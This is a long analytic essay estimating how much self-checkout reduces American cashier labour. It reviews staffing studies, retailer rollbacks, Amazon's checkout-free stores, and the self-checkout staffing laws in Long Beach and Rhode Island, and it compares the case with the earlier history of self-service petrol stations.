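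The researchers conclude that self-checkout often leads to understaffing, but understaffing could instead have led stores to buy the machines. Many retailers say they bought them because they couldn't find workers. The researchers also don't list store type among their adjustments. In the survey, 58 percent of grocery workers had self-checkout in their store, compared with only 5 percent of clothing shop workers. If grocery shops are harder to staff than clothing shops, that alone could produce a gap in understaffing between stores with and without the machines. The researchers recruited respondents through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which may attract people with complaints, although weighting the sample to resemble the wider workforce changed the results little.

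The same team found that workers in stores with self-checkout were 14 percent more likely to say that customers rarely or never treated them with respect, and 12 percent more likely to say that customers often bullied them. These differences are modest, and understaffing had a much stronger link with disrespect. In stores that were always understaffed, 26 percent of workers rarely or never felt respected, compared with 12 percent elsewhere. Customers may be less annoyed by an unhelpful machine than by having nobody to fix it.

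If self-checkout does leave some stores short of staff, part of the apparent saving is work that nobody does. A forecaster who measures the saving from payroll alone would wrongly attribute that part to automation rather than to worse service.

### Comparing stores before and after

Measuring the effect on cashier hours would require payroll records from many stores before and after they installed self-checkout, and from similar stores that never did. *From Human Cashiers to Machine*, by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, comes close to this design. It covers 20 stores of a South Korean office-supplies chain from January 2021 to May 2023. Three stores installed self-checkout at different times, and the other 17 served as the comparison.

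The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison stores from the change in the stores with machines. This removes influences that affected every store, such as the end of pandemic restrictions. Transactions at the staffed tills fell by about 16 percent, the average value of a purchase there rose by about 7 percent, and the number of cashiers working at the tills each day fell by about 4 percent.

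These results fit the staff-time formula reasonably well. Staffed tills handled 16 percent fewer purchases, worth 7 percent more on average, so their sales fell by roughly a tenth. If total sales did not change, s was about 0.1, and even machines that needed no attendants could have saved only about 10 percent of checkout time. The number of cashiers fell by less than half that percentage. Some of the difference may be attendant time, and some may be cashiers having less to do, since each handled about 10 percent fewer transactions.

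But the estimate for cashiers is fragile. An average store had 2.6 cashiers a day, so a 4 percent fall across three stores amounts to about a third of one cashier, and one resignation could have caused that. When the researchers paired each store that had machines with the single most similar store, the number of cashiers rose by 0.7 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they matched each store with two, three or four similar ones, the number fell by about 3 percent. They counted cashiers rather than hours worked, so a store that shortened everyone's shift would show no change. The paper also describes staffing both as stable and as lower.

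In the undergraduate thesis *Is the Cashier Industry Checked Out?*, Sheil (2025) compared the growth of self-checkout with cashier employment by U.S. state and found a negative link that was not statistically significant. The comparison covers at most 50 states, which differ in many other ways, so it could easily miss a real effect of moderate size.

The causal evidence consists of an inconclusive thesis and one study with three treated stores. This is too little to estimate how many American cashier jobs self-checkout has removed, but it casts doubt on forecasts that a store will need almost no cashiers soon after installing the machines.

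### The so-so technology argument

Economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain how a technology can replace workers and still do little for the economy. When a machine takes over a task, firms need fewer people for it, which is the displacement effect. If the machine is also much better or cheaper than the workers were, firms can lower prices and sell more, so they need more people for the remaining tasks. This is the productivity effect. A so-so technology is just good enough for firms to adopt, so it has a displacement effect but little productivity effect. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) adds a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks create work for people.

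Self-checkout is Acemoglu's favourite example of automation that cuts labour costs without making the task more efficient. He says this is because the customer does the work (Robohub, *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*). Moradi and colleagues call it pseudo-automation for the same reason. A cashier interviewed for Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout* described a man who asked to use the staff discount card, saying he worked there because he had rung up his own shopping.

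A rough calculation that includes the shopper's time shows how small the gain may be. At staffed tills in a Singapore supermarket chain, cashiers spent about 40 seconds on the average customer. If a self-checkout attendant spends a quarter of that, each purchase takes 30 fewer seconds of paid work, worth 13 cents at the median American cashier's wage of $15.81 an hour. The University of Illinois researchers found that checking out took about 100 seconds longer at a machine than with a cashier. Leaving queues aside, the switch is a net gain only if shoppers value their time at less than about $4.70 an hour. The 40-second and 100-second figures come from different countries, so the purchases may differ in size. If the American purchases were twice as large, the threshold would be about $9.50.

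The second calculation covers only the store. Suppose a supermarket with sales of $30 million a year uses 400 cashier hours a week, an illustrative figure, and the machines save 31 percent of them, or 123 hours. The extra missing goods cost the equivalent of about 95 hours, and the machines cost 14 to 39. The store is then between 11 hours worse off and 14 hours better off. If the missing goods are valued at what the store paid for them, it gains 18 to 43 hours. In either case, most of the 123 hours of cashier work disappears without leaving the store much money for price cuts.

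A small gain doesn't necessarily make a technology so-so. Barcode scanners are a clear success, but *Raising the Barcode Scanner* (Basker 2012) found, using census data on American stores from 1972 to 1982, that they raised a store's labour productivity by only about 4.5 percent in the first few years. Unlike self-checkout, a scanner saves the cashier's time without taking the customer's.

### Queues and redeployed staff

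Defenders of self-checkout point out that both calculations leave out queues. A shopper with three items who would have waited three minutes for a cashier saves 80 seconds by using an unoccupied machine, even if scanning takes 100 seconds longer. This benefit is probably real for people with small baskets at busy times, and most German users say they use self-checkout to avoid queues. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Self-checkout solutions offer convenience and efficiency*, Costco's chief executive, Ron Vachris, says that tests of a scan-and-go system moved customers through the lines very successfully, but he gives no waiting times.

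How much self-checkout shortens waits depends on what the store does with its cashiers. If it adds machines and keeps all its staffed tills open, almost everyone waits less, but the store saves nothing on cashiers' wages. If it closes staffed tills to save wages, the queues may be no shorter, and some shoppers wait for a machine and then scan their own items.

Full Stack Economics' *Will Amazon's no-checkout technology destroy jobs?* argues that checkout technology might shift workers to other parts of the shop, or lead companies to open more shops. Acemoglu's example leaves out the useful work a cashier does after moving to filling shelves. But each redeployed hour stays on the payroll, so it neither saves labour costs nor adds to job losses. Judging whether self-checkout is a so-so technology would require knowing what workers produce in those hours.

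Ulrich (2026) notes in *The cost of convenience* that many people like having fewer interactions and more autonomy. Scanning their own goods may not be a burden for them, in which case the $4.70 threshold would mean little.

### A checkout machine that helps cashiers

Some Asian supermarkets have automated only the payment. A cashier still scans and packs the goods, and the customer then pays at a separate machine. Gong and Png (2022), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, tested this format in four stores of the Singapore chain.

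Their idea was that doing two jobs makes each of them harder. In their model, a cashier's effort has a cost C(e₁, e₂), where e₁ is the effort put into scanning and e₂ the effort put into taking payment. If working harder at one task makes extra effort at the other more tiring, then

∂²C ÷ (∂e₁ ∂e₂) > 0

and a machine that takes over payment makes faster scanning easier as well.

To test this, they had the 38 cashiers in their sample rotate daily between ordinary tills and the new ones for 38 days, so they could compare each cashier's work at both kinds of till, across 152,000 transactions. Cashiers scanned about 11 percent faster at the new tills, and the slower cashiers improved most. At ordinary tills, cashiers who scanned faster took longer over payment, which supports the explanation. Customers chose their own tills, so differences between customers may account for some of the result,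 but customers at both kinds of till had similar baskets.

In the time records, scanning and packing at an ordinary till took 0.532 minutes per customer, and payment took 0.126. Taking payment out of the cashier's work and speeding up the scanning cuts the cashier's time per customer from 0.658 to 0.474 minutes, so one cashier could serve 39 percent more customers. The measured rise in customers per counter hour was smaller, around 21 percent, probably because cashiers sometimes have nobody to serve.

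Serving 21 percent more customers an hour cuts the counter time per customer by about 17 percent. That is more than half of the 31 percent that self-checkout saves in the example store, even though customers only pay at the machine and don't scan their items. The comparison leaves out the cost of the payment machines and any help that customers need with them. Payment machines let each cashier serve more customers, so they complement cashiers as well as replacing part of their work.

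### The saving across all American cashiers

The 31 percent comes from the staff-time formula. In stores with self-checkout, the machines take 41 percent of sales, as Neerman reports. Assume that attendant time per item is a quarter of cashier time. The fraction of checkout time saved is then

s × (1 − a/c) = 0.41 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.31

A forecaster who used the share of transactions and forgot the attendants would get 54 percent.

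This assumes that c, the time per item at the staffed tills, stays the same. It may rise, since customers bring their hardest purchases to the cashier. One attendant told Moradi and colleagues that people at the staffed tills often had enormous amounts of groceries. But c may also fall, because a big basket needs only one payment. In Singapore, payment took about 19 percent of a cashier's time per customer, so doubling the basket would cut the time per item by about a tenth. The store saves 31 percent if c stays the same, 25 percent if it rises by a tenth, and 37 percent if it falls by a tenth.

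Next, many cashiers work where self-checkout is rare. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that food and beverage shops employ 30 percent of cashiers, general merchandise stores 16 percent, and building-material and garden stores 5 percent. Together that is 51 percent. If every one of these stores had the machines and used them as heavily as the stores in the 41 percent figure, and nobody else had any, the saving in all cashier labour would be

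0.51 × 0.31 = 0.16

Finally, stores may sell more. With 10 percent more goods going through all tills, an illustrative figure,

1.10 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.93

Self-checkout saves 31 percent of the checkout work in a store but reduces the country's cashier labour by about 7 percent.

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they are.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Changed to | Change in cashier labour |
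|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | −7.3% |
| Sales through the machines | 41% | 25% | −0.5% |
| | | 60% | −15.2% |
| Attendant time as a share of cashier time | 25% | 0 | −13.0% |
| | | 50% | −1.5% |
| Cashiers in stores with machines | 51% | 25% | +1.5% |
| | | 70% | −13.7% |
| Growth in goods sold | 10% | 0 | −15.7% |
| | | 20% | +1.2% |

Some of the values come from evidence, and the rest are guesses. The figure of about 25 percent of sales is a rough estimate for American grocers. The 25 percent of cashiers in stores with machines comes from Eom and Schneider, whose respondents reported self-checkout in 58 percent of grocery workplaces, 41 percent of general merchandise stores and 30 percent of miscellaneous shops. They pooled several rounds of surveys, so the current share is probably higher. The 70 percent adds petrol stations, where convenience chains have been installing machines.

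Sales growth affects the result most. Each extra 1 percent of goods sold adds about 0.8 percent to cashier labour, while each extra percentage point of sales at the machines removes about 0.4 percent. Sales would have to grow by about 19 percent to cancel the whole saving, which would take roughly nine years at 2 percent a year. Online orders weaken the effect of sales growth because those goods never reach a till. The number of stores with machines and the share of sales through them matter nearly as much as sales growth. Attendant time matters least, although raising it from none to half of a cashier's time still changes the result by more than 11 percentage points.

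Errors in the assumptions compound because the formula multiplies them. Before any growth in sales, the saving in national cashier labour is about 6 percent if a quarter of sales go through the machines and attendants take half as much time as cashiers would. It is 42 percent if the machines take 60 percent of sales, need no attendants, and are in stores that employ 70 percent of cashiers. A forecaster who is too optimistic about each step can end up with several times the true figure.

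The official employment figures count many attendants as cashiers. If BLS put them in another occupation, the same change in the shops would appear as a 13 percent fall in the number of cashiers instead of 7 percent.

The formula also measures hours, whereas BLS counts jobs, and many cashiers work part-time. The manager who didn't replace a twenty-hour cashier removed one job from the count but only half a full-time week of work. A manager who cut two hours a week from each of ten cashiers would save the same twenty hours without changing the number of jobs.

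## Retailers and governments that have restricted self-checkout

Since 2022 several chains have removed self-checkout machines or limited what customers may take to them, and since 2025 three Californian cities and the state of Rhode Island have passed laws on staffing them. In the staff-time formula, these changes lower s, the self-checkout share, or raise a, the attendant time per item. The estimate that self-checkout cuts American cashier labour by about 7 percent assumes instead that stores with the machines keep using them freely.

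### Dollar General

The largest reversal came from Dollar General, an American chain of small discount shops. In March 2024 it offered self-checkout in more than 14,000 stores, according to American Banker's *The state of self-checkout at major retail stores*. That month it announced that it would remove the machines from 300 stores and convert some or all of the machines in about 9,000 others to staffed tills (Morris 2024, *Dollar General yanks self-checkout in almost 10,000 stores*). It limited purchases at the remaining machines to five items. The company then expanded the removals to 12,000 stores in 2024, according to TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026), which would leave machines in about one in seven of the original stores.

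Dollar General's chief executive, Todd Vasos, told investors that customers wanted more "personal engagement" with staff and that the change could have "a material and positive impact on shrink". In 2025 the company named lower shrink as a main reason for its higher gross profit margin. It had also reduced its product range and inventory, so removing the machines can't account for all of the improvement.

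The chain probably gave up little labour saving. If self-checkout adds the average 0.26 percent of sales to shrink, a shop with illustrative sales of $2 million a year loses $5,200 a year, the cost of about six cashier hours a week at the median American wage. Six hours are hard to save in a shop with only one or two people at the front, as the experts Fejes interviewed in Germany would have predicted. A forecaster who counted stores with machines would have counted all 14,000 as automated.

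The reversal also had little effect on cashier employment nationally. Even if each of the 12,000 stores added 20 hours of checkout work a week, a generous assumption, the total would be 240,000 hours a week, or 6,000 full-time jobs, about 0.2 percent of American cashiers.

### Item limits at Target

Target tested a ten-item limit in 200 stores from the autumn of 2023. On 17 March 2024 it extended the limit to most of its nearly 2,000 stores. According to Target, self-checkout in the test stores was twice as fast as before. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because a ten-item limit makes the average self-checkout purchase smaller and so quicker, even if nobody scans any faster. Waiting times across all tills would be better evidence.

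Item limits on self-checkout move a much larger share of the scanning than of the customers to staffed checkouts. In a hypothetical store with 100 customers, 50 buy five items each, 30 buy fifteen and 20 buy fifty. The half who buy five items account for only 250 of the 1,700 items sold.

| Limit at self-checkout | Customers who may use it | Share of goods they buy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
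| 15 items | 80% | 41% |
| 10 items | 50% | 15% |

With a ten-item limit, half the customers can still use the machines, but s can't rise above 0.15. If attendants spend a quarter as much time per item as cashiers, the store saves at most 11 percent of its checkout time, compared with 31 percent in the earlier example. The real saving would be a little higher, because taking payment for five items keeps a cashier nearly as long as taking payment for fifty. Shoppers would still see a store full of self-checkouts, although most of the labour saving would be gone.

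### Walmart, Booths, Wegmans and Costco

Walmart offers self-checkout in almost all its stores but has removed it from some individual stores. It took the machines out of three stores in New Mexico in 2023, and later out of stores in Shrewsbury, Missouri, and in Cleveland. In March 2026 it removed them from its South Philadelphia store, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Walmart's rollback of self-checkout continues. This time in South Philadelphia*. The other four Walmarts in the city kept theirs.

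The South Philadelphia store also kept a few self-checkout machines for its Spark drivers, independent contractors who deliver Walmart's orders. Some goods ordered online therefore pass through self-checkout, where a contractor scans them instead of a cashier or the customer.

Booths, a grocery chain in northern England, removed most of its self-checkouts in November 2023, saying that service by employees "delivers a better customer experience". The American supermarket Wegmans dropped its scan-and-go app in 2022 because of losses. This is consistent with the audits of scan-and-go baskets, in which customers had not paid for about 4 percent of the goods.

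Costco has largely removed self-checkout from its warehouses, according to Mahoning Matters' *Walmart, Target, and Costco make key self-checkout changes*. Employees now scan some members' goods before the members reach the till, and Costco is testing pay stations where those members finish in about eight seconds. This arrangement is close to the format that Gong and Png studied in Singapore.

### Theft or customer service?

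Companies tend to say they make these changes to improve service. Walmart's spokesperson cited feedback from employees and customers, "local shopping patterns" and the needs of each community. Outside analysts more often suspect that theft is the reason. In a discussion on the trade site RetailWire, retail consultant Frank Margolis called the retreat from self-checkout "almost entirely shrink-related", using the industry term for inventory loss, which includes theft.

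The analysts haven't seen the stores' records, but a retailer has an obvious reason not to publicly accuse a neighbourhood of theft. The discount chain Five Below did cite theft, and Vasos mentioned both reasons. Walmart chose only one Philadelphia store out of five, which also suggests a local cause, since a general belief that shoppers prefer cashiers would apply to all five. Theft is a good candidate because shrink varies a great deal from store to store, and basket size is another.

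The two explanations are hard to separate because they predict many of the same closures. Yanliu Huang, a marketing professor at Drexel University who coauthored a 2024 study finding that self-checkout can hurt customer loyalty, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people who have to do the checkout work themselves may be less satisfied, though some prefer the machines when they have only a few items. Stores where people buy a lot at once would then have more dissatisfied customers and more scanning errors, which are more common with large baskets.

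The reason for the removals matters for forecasts, because if theft is behind them, better detection could bring the machines back. Bill Miller, who runs the American arm of the retail software company GK Software, argues that cameras and AI can tell a completed scan from a missed one during the purchase. Miller has a commercial interest in such technology, and Margolis doubts that the public will put up with any delay while the software decides. Neil Saunders of the research firm GlobalData prefers radio tags, which let Uniqlo customers check out without scanning anything. Neither technology would help much if shoppers mainly want a person to serve them.

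### Amazon's checkout-free stores

Amazon tried to remove scanning altogether in its checkout-free grocery stores. The technology news site The Information reported that in 2022 people had to review about 700 of every 1,000 purchases. Amazon called this inaccurate and said the workers mainly labelled video to train the software, and confirmed only a small minority of purchases, when the system was unsure. TechSpot writes that Amazon abandoned the stores after admitting that it had "simply passed the work on to remote cashiers in India", but Amazon made no such admission.

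The disagreement is about what share of purchases needed a review. If a review takes one minute, an illustrative figure, then 700 reviews per 1,000 purchases average 42 seconds a purchase. Cashiers in the Singapore study spent about 40 seconds on each customer, so the stores would have saved no labour and only moved it to people on lower wages. If 50 purchases in 1,000 needed a review, the average would be three seconds and the stores would have saved labour. Amazon has not published the records that would settle the disagreement.

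In 2024 Amazon replaced the system in its larger American supermarkets with trolleys that scan goods as shoppers add them. In January 2026 it said it would close its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops. It still sells the technology to other businesses, such as shops in stadiums and airports, where people buy a few things in a hurry.

### Retailers' plans for 2026

The removals have encouraged reports that retailers in general are retreating from self-checkout. In a 2026 survey of 340 retailers by Toast, a company that sells tills and payment systems, 36 percent planned to invest in self-checkout, down seven percentage points from a year earlier. TechSpot reports that it was the least popular technology in the survey and the only one in which interest fell.

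Seven points is less than it looks. If Toast surveyed a random 340 retailers in both years, the margin of error for the change is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 340 + 0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 340) = 0.073

or about 7.3 points. Chance alone could produce a fall of seven. The survey also counts a corner shop and a national chain equally unless Toast weighted the answers, and it covers plans, which are easier to change than orders.

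More than a third of retailers plan to spend money on self-checkout, and American purchases of the machines recovered in 2025, which does not look like a retreat. Saunders calls it "a selective scaling back". Sheridan Trent, of the payments consultancy TSG, told American Banker that she expected more stores to keep self-checkout only for small purchases. If she is right, the number of machines could keep rising while s stays flat.

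### Long Beach's staffing ordinance

Long Beach, California, was the first American city to set staffing levels for self-checkout. On 1 April 2025 its council asked for a study of a rule requiring one employee for every two machines. The city manager, Thomas Modica, replied in June in *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* (2025) that the city had no local data linking theft to self-checkout. Shoplifting reports rose from 1,705 in 2023 to 2,519 in 2024, but in early 2025 they were about 8 percent lower than a year earlier.

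The council relied on poor evidence from elsewhere. It cited a survey of 93 retailers, evidently Beck's from 2022, which recorded their opinions about losses. Supporters of the ordinance also claimed that self-checkout accounts for nearly half of all malicious losses in retail. This looks like a misreading of the same survey, in which retailers guessed that 48 percent of the losses at self-checkout were malicious.

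The council passed the ordinance anyway, with one employee for every three machines instead of two. It took effect on 22 September 2025. Rosenquist and Sarchet, in *Checkout Checkmate*, a guide from the employment law firm Littler, set out its terms. It covers drugstores, food shops of more than 15,000 square feet, and stores of more than 85,000 square feet that give at least a tenth of their floor to untaxed food. These stores must:

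- keep at least one staffed till open whenever self-checkout is open
- give the employees who watch the machines no other duties that interfere with watching
- limit self-checkout to 15 items
- keep goods that need an identity check, a tag removed or a cabinet unlocked away from the machines

Managers don't count towards the ratio.

Modica had estimated that enforcement by the city would require three to five more staff and cost between $500,000 and $1 million. The council left enforcement to employees and customers, who can sue. The penalty starts at $100 per employee per day and rises by $100 a day to a maximum of $1,000. A ten-day violation affecting 20 employees would bring a penalty of $110,000.

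### How the stores in Long Beach responded

The ordinance covered about 19 stores. All four Vons supermarkets closed their self-checkouts, as did an Albertsons owned by the same company. The Ralphs supermarkets kept theirs open, the Long Beach Post reported.

Vons put up signs that blamed the rule against selling locked-up goods through the machines. Nate Rose of the California Grocers Association said a product may be in a locked cabinet in one store and on an open shelf in another, so the machines need data on how each store keeps it. Union contracts make Vons's explanation more believable. According to an article republished by United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) Local 99, Albertsons and Kroger, which owns Ralphs, had agreed to similar restrictions in new contracts that year, but apparently not to a ban on locked goods. If Vons could accept most of the rules in a contract, the locked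 goods may have been the obstacle.

But Ralphs had to follow the same rule and stayed open, and the closures lasted longer than a quick software update would take. About two months later, three of the four Vons still had no self-checkout, the Long Beach Post reported, and workers at the downtown branch said the company planned to remove the machines. Customers also can't sue under a contract. The risk of lawsuits may have mattered more to Albertsons than the cost of staff.

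The staffing rule also raises labor costs enough to matter. If each machine handles two thirds as many items as a cashier, going from six machines per attendant to three doubles attendant time per item, from a quarter of a cashier's to half. The table assumes that 41 percent of sales, the average, go through the machines, and it sets the staff time of a store without self-checkout at 100.

| What the store does | Checkout staff time |
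|---|---|
| Six machines per attendant, as before | 69 |
| Three machines per attendant | 80 |
| Closes self-checkout and replaces every saved hour | 100 |
| Closes self-checkout and hires nobody | 69, with longer queues |

If each machine handles only a third as many items as a cashier, a store with one attendant for every three machines saves no labor compared with opening another staffed till.

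The ordinance allows any of the last three responses. Derek Smith, political director of UFCW Local 324, the branch that campaigned for it, acknowledged that it doesn't require stores to keep self-checkout open, but hoped they would put people back on the tills. A worker at the downtown Vons said that staffing had declined over the past year and that several colleagues routinely worked overtime. This is one person's account of one store, but it shows why closing self-checkout doesn't necessarily create jobs.

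Costa Mesa and Santa Ana, also in southern California, adopted nearly identical ordinances that took effect in April and June 2026 (Rosenquist and Stilley, *From Long Beach to Providence*, 2026). The three cities have a combined population of less than a million.

### Rhode Island's law

Rhode Island was the first state to pass a law of this kind. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) became law on 18 June 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike the Californian ordinances, it requires a grocery store to have one staffed till open for every three self-checkouts in operation. Anyone who watches the machines must have no other duties, but the law does not require a particular number of attendants.

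In both Rhode Island and Long Beach, a store with six self-checkout machines open needs at least three workers. Rhode Island requires two staffed tills, so two of the workers scan goods, and in practice a third has to watch the machines. Long Beach requires one staffed till and two attendants.

The ratio puts a ceiling on s when every till is busy. Three machines that each handle a fraction r of a cashier's items, next to one cashier, take

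s = 3r ÷ (1 + 3r)

of the goods. That is 50 percent if r is one third and 67 percent if r is two thirds. The stores in Hopkins's study put 41 percent of their sales through the machines, so a typical store could meet the Rhode Island ratio over the day without changing much. The rule would bind mainly in quiet hours, when a store might otherwise run six machines and one till. Lawmakers exempted the quietest of those, before 8 a.m. and after 8 p.m., along with declared emergencies and severe weather.

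The fines are small. A first violation brings only a written warning. After that, a store pays four hours of wages at its highest hourly rate for clerks for each day of violation, up to $500. Staffing one more till from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. takes twelve hours of wages, so breaking the rule is cheaper than obeying it unless the best-paid clerk earns at least three times what the extra cashier does. A store that still does not comply 30 days after notice also breaks the state's deceptive trade practices law, and that threat probably matters more than the fine.

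### Bills in other places

California's legislature has twice considered a statewide rule. Senate Bill 1446, in 2024, would have required one employee for every two machines but failed in the Assembly. Its successor, Senate Bill 442, dropped the ratio. Its requirements were one staffed till, a 15-item limit, attendants with no other duties and 60 days' notice before a store introduced self-checkout, with penalties of $1,000 per violation per day up to $200,000.

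The text of SB 442 supports the bill with loss figures that match doubtful estimates from Grabango, which sells checkout-free technology (CalMatters, *SB 442*, 2025).

SB 442 did not get past the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which postponed its hearing on 29 August 2025. A year later, the committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) listed decisions on several other bills by the same senator, Lola Smallwood-Cuevas, but not on SB 442. The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

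In October 2026, a San Francisco supervisor (council member) proposed a city ordinance requiring a cashier for every three self-checkout machines in grocery stores and drugstores (Hughes, 2026, *SF supe proposes ordinance*).

Bills were also pending in New York City, Anaheim, Massachusetts and Ohio in mid-2026, according to Rosenquist and Stilley, while bills in Connecticut and Washington state had died when the legislatures adjourned. PYMNTS's *Self-Checkout Rules Could Reshape Store Tech Spending* (2026) adds Tennessee and Oklahoma to the states that have considered restrictions. Such proposals predate the recent concern about theft. In 2019 the Oregon branch of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, submitted a ballot measure to limit each grocery store to two machines, but it never reached the ballot.

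Most of these attempts have failed or stalled, so forecasters should not assume that such laws will spread quickly. But other states may still follow Rhode Island, the first to pass one. Long Beach was the first city to pass such an ordinance, and two neighbouring cities copied it within nine months.

### Age checks

California restricted self-checkout earlier, in 2011, when it banned stores from selling alcohol through the machines. Legislators had heard evidence that too few staff, inconsistent monitoring and technical failures were letting people buy alcohol illegally. Long Beach's ordinance extends the ban to everything that requires identification, including tobacco, and SB 442 would have done the same across the state. Rhode Island's law has no such rule.

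A ban on selling alcohol at self-checkout reduces staff time by lowering a, because checking ages is one of the interruptions that attendants report most often. But it also increases staff time by lowering s. The drop in s is larger than the value of the alcohol alone would account for, because a shopper with one bottle of wine takes the whole basket to the cashier.

A shop that sells alcohol in California must by law keep a staffed till, however good its machines are. SB 442 says that some stores that do not sell alcohol had eliminated people from checkout entirely. The bill argues for more regulation and names no stores, but one would expect this difference. Software can check a customer's age, as the German debit card does, so the staffed till is required by law and not by a limit of the technology. Frey and Osborne deliberately left regulation out of their probabilities, although it already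 applied to many cashiers two years before they published.

### Theft, prices and jobs

Unions argue that having more staff deters theft and protects workers. Smith told LAist that employees were overseeing as many as five or six machines, which made theft easier and frustrated customers who needed help (*Long Beach is first city in the nation to impose new check-out*). Rose called the theft argument "a misnomer" because most stores discourage employees from intervening when somebody steals.

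Rose's point applies better to determined shoplifters than to shoppers who miss a scan. Most shoppers who get a prompt correct the error, and an attendant with time to look can prompt them too. But nobody has measured how Long Beach's staffing ratio affects shrink, and a citywide fall in shoplifting reports would not be evidence of an effect, since reports were already falling before the ordinance.

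Grocers also warn of higher prices. At the supermarket with sales of $30 million a year and 400 checkout hours a week, going from six machines per attendant to three would add an estimated 41 hours of work a week. At the national median wage, that costs about $33,700 a year, or 0.11 percent of sales, which is 11 cents on a $100 grocery bill. Payroll taxes and the higher wages in coastal California would add to this, but even twice the cost would be hard to notice on a receipt. A modest fall in shrink would cancel it. The argument about convenience is stronger, because customers wait longer when a store closes its machines and hires nobody.

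Rhode Island's politicians spoke more openly about employment. Representative Megan Cotter, the bill's sponsor, said "this is a jobs issue" and argued that stores use self-checkout to cut staff and hours (Rhode Island General Assembly, *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed*, 2026). Governor Dan McKee said the state was "protecting jobs". Californian cities have a legal reason to talk about safety instead. Modica had advised that an ordinance needs a reasonable factual connection to a legitimate public purpose, and that the grocers would probably sue.

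How many jobs the law protects depends on how many stores were below the ratio to begin with. Rhode Island will be a better test than Long Beach, where 19 stores are too few to tell. From January 2027, researchers could compare Rhode Island's grocery payrolls with those just across the border in Connecticut and Massachusetts, as long as neither state passes a law of its own.

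## How forecasts for other self-service and office jobs turned out

Cashiers could be an unusual case. BLS's 1988 round of employment projections also covered three other occupations whose work was passing to machines or customers: service station attendants (who fill drivers' tanks), typists (including full-time word processor operators) and bank tellers.

| Occupation | 1988 | Projected for 2000 | Actual 2000 | Projected change | Actual change |
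|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service station attendants | 308,000 | 331,000 | 140,000 | +7.4% | −54.6% |
| Word processors and typists | 985,000 | 924,000 | 482,000 | −6.2% | −51.1% |
| Bank tellers | 522,000 | 546,000 | 555,000 | +4.6% | +6.2% |

BLS projected 191,000 more attendants and 442,000 more typists than there were in 2000. Alpert and Auyer put these errors at 137 and 92 percent of the actual numbers. But BLS projected a fifth too few cashiers. Its teller forecast was off by only 1.6 percent, though that was largely luck.

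### How drivers replaced attendants

BLS expected slow growth in jobs for petrol station attendants because it thought repair work would move elsewhere. Most stations did stop offering repairs, but they also had drivers fill their own tanks.

Self-service fuel was already widespread when BLS made its projection. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, trace it to a Los Angeles station in 1947. About 1 percent of American stations offered it in 1969, 38 percent in 1977 and 71 percent in 1987. But stations that offered self-service often kept some attended pumps, so the 71 percent overstates the share of fuel that drivers pumped themselves. Counts of stores with self-checkout overstate its use in the same way.

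Basker and colleagues used census records of individual stations from 1977 to 1992 to estimate how much labour the change saved. Their model is

station staff = L₀ + α_f × F + α_s × S

L₀ is the staff a station needs regardless of how much fuel it sells. F and S are the fuel sold at full-service and self-service pumps, in units of 278,460 gallons. One unit is the amount an attendant working 34 hours a week could pump in a year if every customer bought 10.5 gallons and took four minutes. The preferred estimates are about 1.58 for α_f and 1.22 for α_s, so self-service needs roughly a quarter less attendant labour for the same fuel. With self-service, a station selling 700,000 gallons a year would need three attendants instead of four.

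A saving of a quarter can't explain why the occupation lost more than half its jobs. Much of the rest of the decline probably came from a change in what the staff did. Stations closed their repair bays and opened convenience stores, where employees took money and stocked shelves. Total employment at places selling petrol rose from 721,300 in 1977 to 922,062 in 1997, even though the number of these places fell by about 25,000. Among petrol station workers, the share who called themselves attendants fell from about 46 percent in 1979 to 27 percent in 1992.

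Some of the lost attendant jobs therefore became cashier jobs, so BLS may have underestimated cashiers partly because it overestimated attendants. But even if all 191,000 missing attendants had become cashiers, they would make up only 28 percent of the cashiers BLS failed to foresee.

### Why the pump needs less help than the checkout

A petrol pump sells one product in a few grades, so the driver has no items to identify. The meter measures all the fuel as it flows, so there is no equivalent of a missed scan. Pumps also have no weight alerts, loose fruit or security tags, which take up a lot of attendants' time in supermarkets.

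Theft is also easier to prevent, because a station can require payment before it switches the pump on. A card reader on the pump can take this payment without any staff. One Kentucky company was planning such readers in 1983, but they spread slowly. Ten years later Mobil, the leading installer, had them in fewer than a quarter of its stations. The estimated saving of a quarter comes from the years before most stations had readers, so later savings were probably larger. In the staff-time formula, prepayment and card readers bring *a*, the attendant time, close to zero. The Netherlands has petrol stations with no employees.

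Drivers also saved money by pumping their own petrol. Basker and colleagues estimate that full-service petrol cost about 7 percent more than self-service in 1982, or about 11 cents a gallon in 1992 dollars. Supermarkets generally charge the same price at self-checkout as at a staffed till, so a shopper who dislikes scanning has no financial reason to do it.

Converting one pump to self-service saved a station about $1,680 a year in pay, but the self-service discount reduced its revenue by $5,740 to $10,740 a year. Basker and colleagues think stations were charging drivers who insisted on service far more than the service cost. Those drivers became scarce, and by the early 1990s full service had almost disappeared except in places that required it.

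Attendants also used to check oil, water and belts at each visit, but these duties shrank along with their main one as newer cars needed oil changes less often and, from the 1980s, some had warning lights. Supermarket cashiers, by contrast, still have to check ages and handle returns no matter how many customers scan their own shopping.

Part of the apparent gain in efficiency at fuel stations came from uncounted, unpaid work by customers. For stations without shops or repair bays, Basker and colleagues compared fuel sold per employee with a measure adjusted for customers' labour. The gap between the two grew from 7.5 percent in 1977 to 20 percent in 1992.

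### New Jersey's ban on self-service fuel

New Jersey has banned self-service fuel since 1949 and Oregon introduced a ban in 1951, so the two states are a useful comparison with the rest of the country. Supporters of such bans cited public safety and jobs, as supporters of the self-checkout laws do now.

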